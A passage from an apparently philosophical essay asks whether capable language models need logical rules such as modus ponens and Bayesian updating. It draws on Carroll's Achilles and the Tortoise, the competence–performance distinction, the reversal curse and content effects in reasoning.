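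*Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2023) develops Cherniak's idea by treating beliefs as answers to questions. A minimally rational believer also believes the parts of each belief, which are the things the belief entails that answer smaller questions. "What did Hawthorne compose?" and "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" are different questions, and neither is obviously part of the other. A model with the reversal curse might therefore count as minimally rational on this account, though not on Cherniak's.

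### Competence and performance

People who believe that reasoning requires rules can reply that a system has the rule but something else interferes with its use. Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, or underlying knowledge of the language, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this distinction to argue that experiments such as Wason's can't show that people are irrational. He argued that our standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's intuitions, which also reflect their competence, so errors must be lapses in performance. Edward Stein rejected this argument in *Without Good Reason* (1996) and treated the quality of human reasoning competence as an empirical question.

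Cohen's defence doesn't extend to language models, because nobody derives the standards of logic from the models' intuitions. Stein's approach does, but it needs a way to identify lapses. Otherwise, any failure could be dismissed as a lapse, and none would count as evidence that a model lacks a rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest a way to identify them. People can often handle more difficult sentences with more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they knew the grammar and lacked only the resources to apply it.

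Chain of thought, which lets a language model write out intermediate steps, reduced the content effect in the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied. Instructions can also be enough, since an ordinary Qwen3 model nearly always followed textbook logic when Ozeki and colleagues told it to. Judged by these results, the models could use formal logic but didn't always do so.

The reversal curse looks less like an occasional lapse, because GPT-3 stayed at or near zero accuracy on reversed questions even with more paraphrases, training examples and parameters. Reasoning in writing can help, but mainly by letting the model propose answers and check them in the direction it learned.

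Competence is also hard to separate from memory in a language model. Fodor and Pylyshyn use the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Adding tape gives the machine more memory without changing its program. A language model's weights contain both its facts and its procedures, so we can't easily attribute a failure to memory and conclude that the model has the rule.

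The same example weakens one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments. They claimed that neural networks can't have expandable memory, because adding units changes the connections and so changes the machine. But a model that writes out its reasoning can in effect expand its memory without changing any weights, because it can store and reuse intermediate results up to the limit of its context window.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

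A developer might hope to give a model a missing rule by stating it in the training text or the prompt. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed why stating a rule isn't enough. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the Tortoise consider two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
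- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks him to grant D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and still doesn't accept Z. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand steps and is no closer to getting the Tortoise to accept Z.

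Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* attracted no replies in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction of the same title (2017), but philosophers now treat it as a classic. Achilles keeps adding statements for the Tortoise to accept, but accepting any number of statements is not the same as drawing the conclusion. A model whose prompt contained every law of logic would be in the same position if nothing in its weights led it from premises to conclusions. An instruction to apply modus ponens works only on a model that already tends to follow instructions.

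Harman argues that the Tortoise lacks a disposition to draw the conclusion. Some readers take the dialogue to show that logic must consist of rules as well as truths, but Harman replies that the Tortoise could also accept the rule "From A and B infer Z" and still not infer Z. He adds that every kind of inference requires such dispositions, so the dialogue doesn't show that logic has a special role in inference.

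Carroll's regress supports only a very low minimum of rule-following. Any system that reasons must take some steps without first consulting another premise, but those steps needn't be general or even logical. A model that produces "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" already takes such a step. A system with a separate habit for every conclusion would also meet the requirement, even though it would be like the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

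A model constantly encounters premises that nobody has written before, and it can't have a separate habit for each. This is a good reason to expect a highly capable model to have some general patterns of inference, but these patterns could still fail on unusual content or on facts stored in its weights.

### Modus ponens

Neither failure is evidence that a capable system can do without modus ponens. Lampinen and colleagues note that most people in Wason's task choose the D card, which modus ponens requires. Language models are also good at modus ponens when the premises are in context. Joishy and colleagues found that factually false content made little difference to how well models applied it, and even ordinary chat models got almost every example right in the study by Ozeki and colleagues.

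One-way storage can even help with modus ponens, because training on "A implies B" makes B more likely after A, which is the step the rule permits. Models have difficulty when an answer requires linking two stored conditionals, as Zhu, Huang and colleagues showed, or when the question starts from B.

Both people and capable models thus apply modus ponens reliably to premises in front of them. Showing that capability doesn't require this rule would take an example of a capable system without it. Neither people nor these models provide one, though that doesn't prove the rule is required.

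### Statistical updating

Statistical updating means revising probabilities based on evidence, ideally by Bayes' rule. Capable systems can do without a complete version of it, and we can know this without experiments. Harman argues that finite creatures can reason with probabilities only in special cases, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. A full set of probabilities for n yes-or-no statements takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 1,023 for 10 statements and more than 10³⁰ for 100.

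Experiments on whether people update their beliefs well in simpler cases have given inconsistent results. Lampinen and colleagues mention base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging whether a particular case is an example of it. This effect depends on the experiment's design, and several studies have found the opposite. Content effects on logical problems have been much more consistent.

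Language models learn by adjusting probabilities to fit text, so they depend on at least a partial form of statistical learning. The reversal curse shows one way in which it is partial. Suppose that thirty names are equally common and that each of thirty descriptions is equally likely to belong to any name. A learner then raises the probability of "the director of *A Journey Through Time*" given "Daphne Barrington" from 1/30 to 0.97, and changes nothing for the other names. By Bayes' rule, the probability of her name given the description should rise from 1/30 to

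0.97 / (0.97 + 29 × 1/30) ≈ 0.50

GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. In the published abstract, Berglund and colleagues describe the curse in statistical terms, as a failure to generalise "a prevalent pattern" in the training data. In an earlier version, they also called it "a basic failure of logical deduction".

Belief bias, by contrast, could result from sensible updating. Suppose that 80% of the arguments with plausible conclusions that a reasoner has met were valid, and that its own check of an argument's logic is right 70% of the time. If the check finds a plausible argument invalid, the probability that the argument is in fact valid is

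(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The reasoner's best guess is still "valid". With the same expectations but a check that was right 95% of the time, the probability of validity would fall to about 0.17, and the best guess would be "invalid". Researchers deliberately remove the link between plausibility and validity from their problems, so expectations that help elsewhere become misleading.

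Nobody has shown that language models combine the two sources of evidence in this way. The calculation does show that a content effect can arise in a system that has a logical rule but applies it unreliably. If models do combine the evidence this way, that would also explain why chain of thought can reduce the effect without changing the plausibility the model assigns to statements.

### Answering at once and reasoning first

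In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "MT". Most readers have to think about it, even though they know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. Finding the answer makes information they already had available for a new purpose. Elga and Rayo hold that rationality requires ordinary agents to be logically competent and to engage often in trains of thought like this, which bring together their separate pieces of information. It doesn't require them to see every consequence at once.

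By that standard, a model that has no chance to reason before answering lacks something that rational agents depend on. The evidence that a capable system can do without a rule, or without one of its uses, therefore differs between the two ways of answering:

| What the system lacks | Models answering at once | Models that reason first |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | No evidence for reversal or modus ponens, which models can apply in context | No evidence |
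| Its use on stored facts | Strong evidence, for facts that training stated in one order | Largely untested; searching for the answer should work when there are few candidates |
| Its use on every content | Strong evidence, from models and people | Weaker evidence, because the content effect shrinks |
| Its use without deliberation | Good evidence for some inferences, such as judging syllogisms | Does not apply |

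Reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee a correct inference. In DERELAB, GPT-5-mini often kept its earlier conclusion even after recognising that new information had weakened it. But most of the clear failures come from models that answered immediately, while the best evidence of high capability comes from long problems that a model can work through in writing. This evidence supports the conclusion that a highly capable system needn't get these inferences right immediately, but not that it could do without them when it has time to reason.

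Deliberation also depends on inferences that the model makes immediately. The model writes each step in a chain of thought by predicting the next tokens from the text so far. If every step needed another chain of thought to justify it, the model would never reach a conclusion, like Achilles with his notebook.
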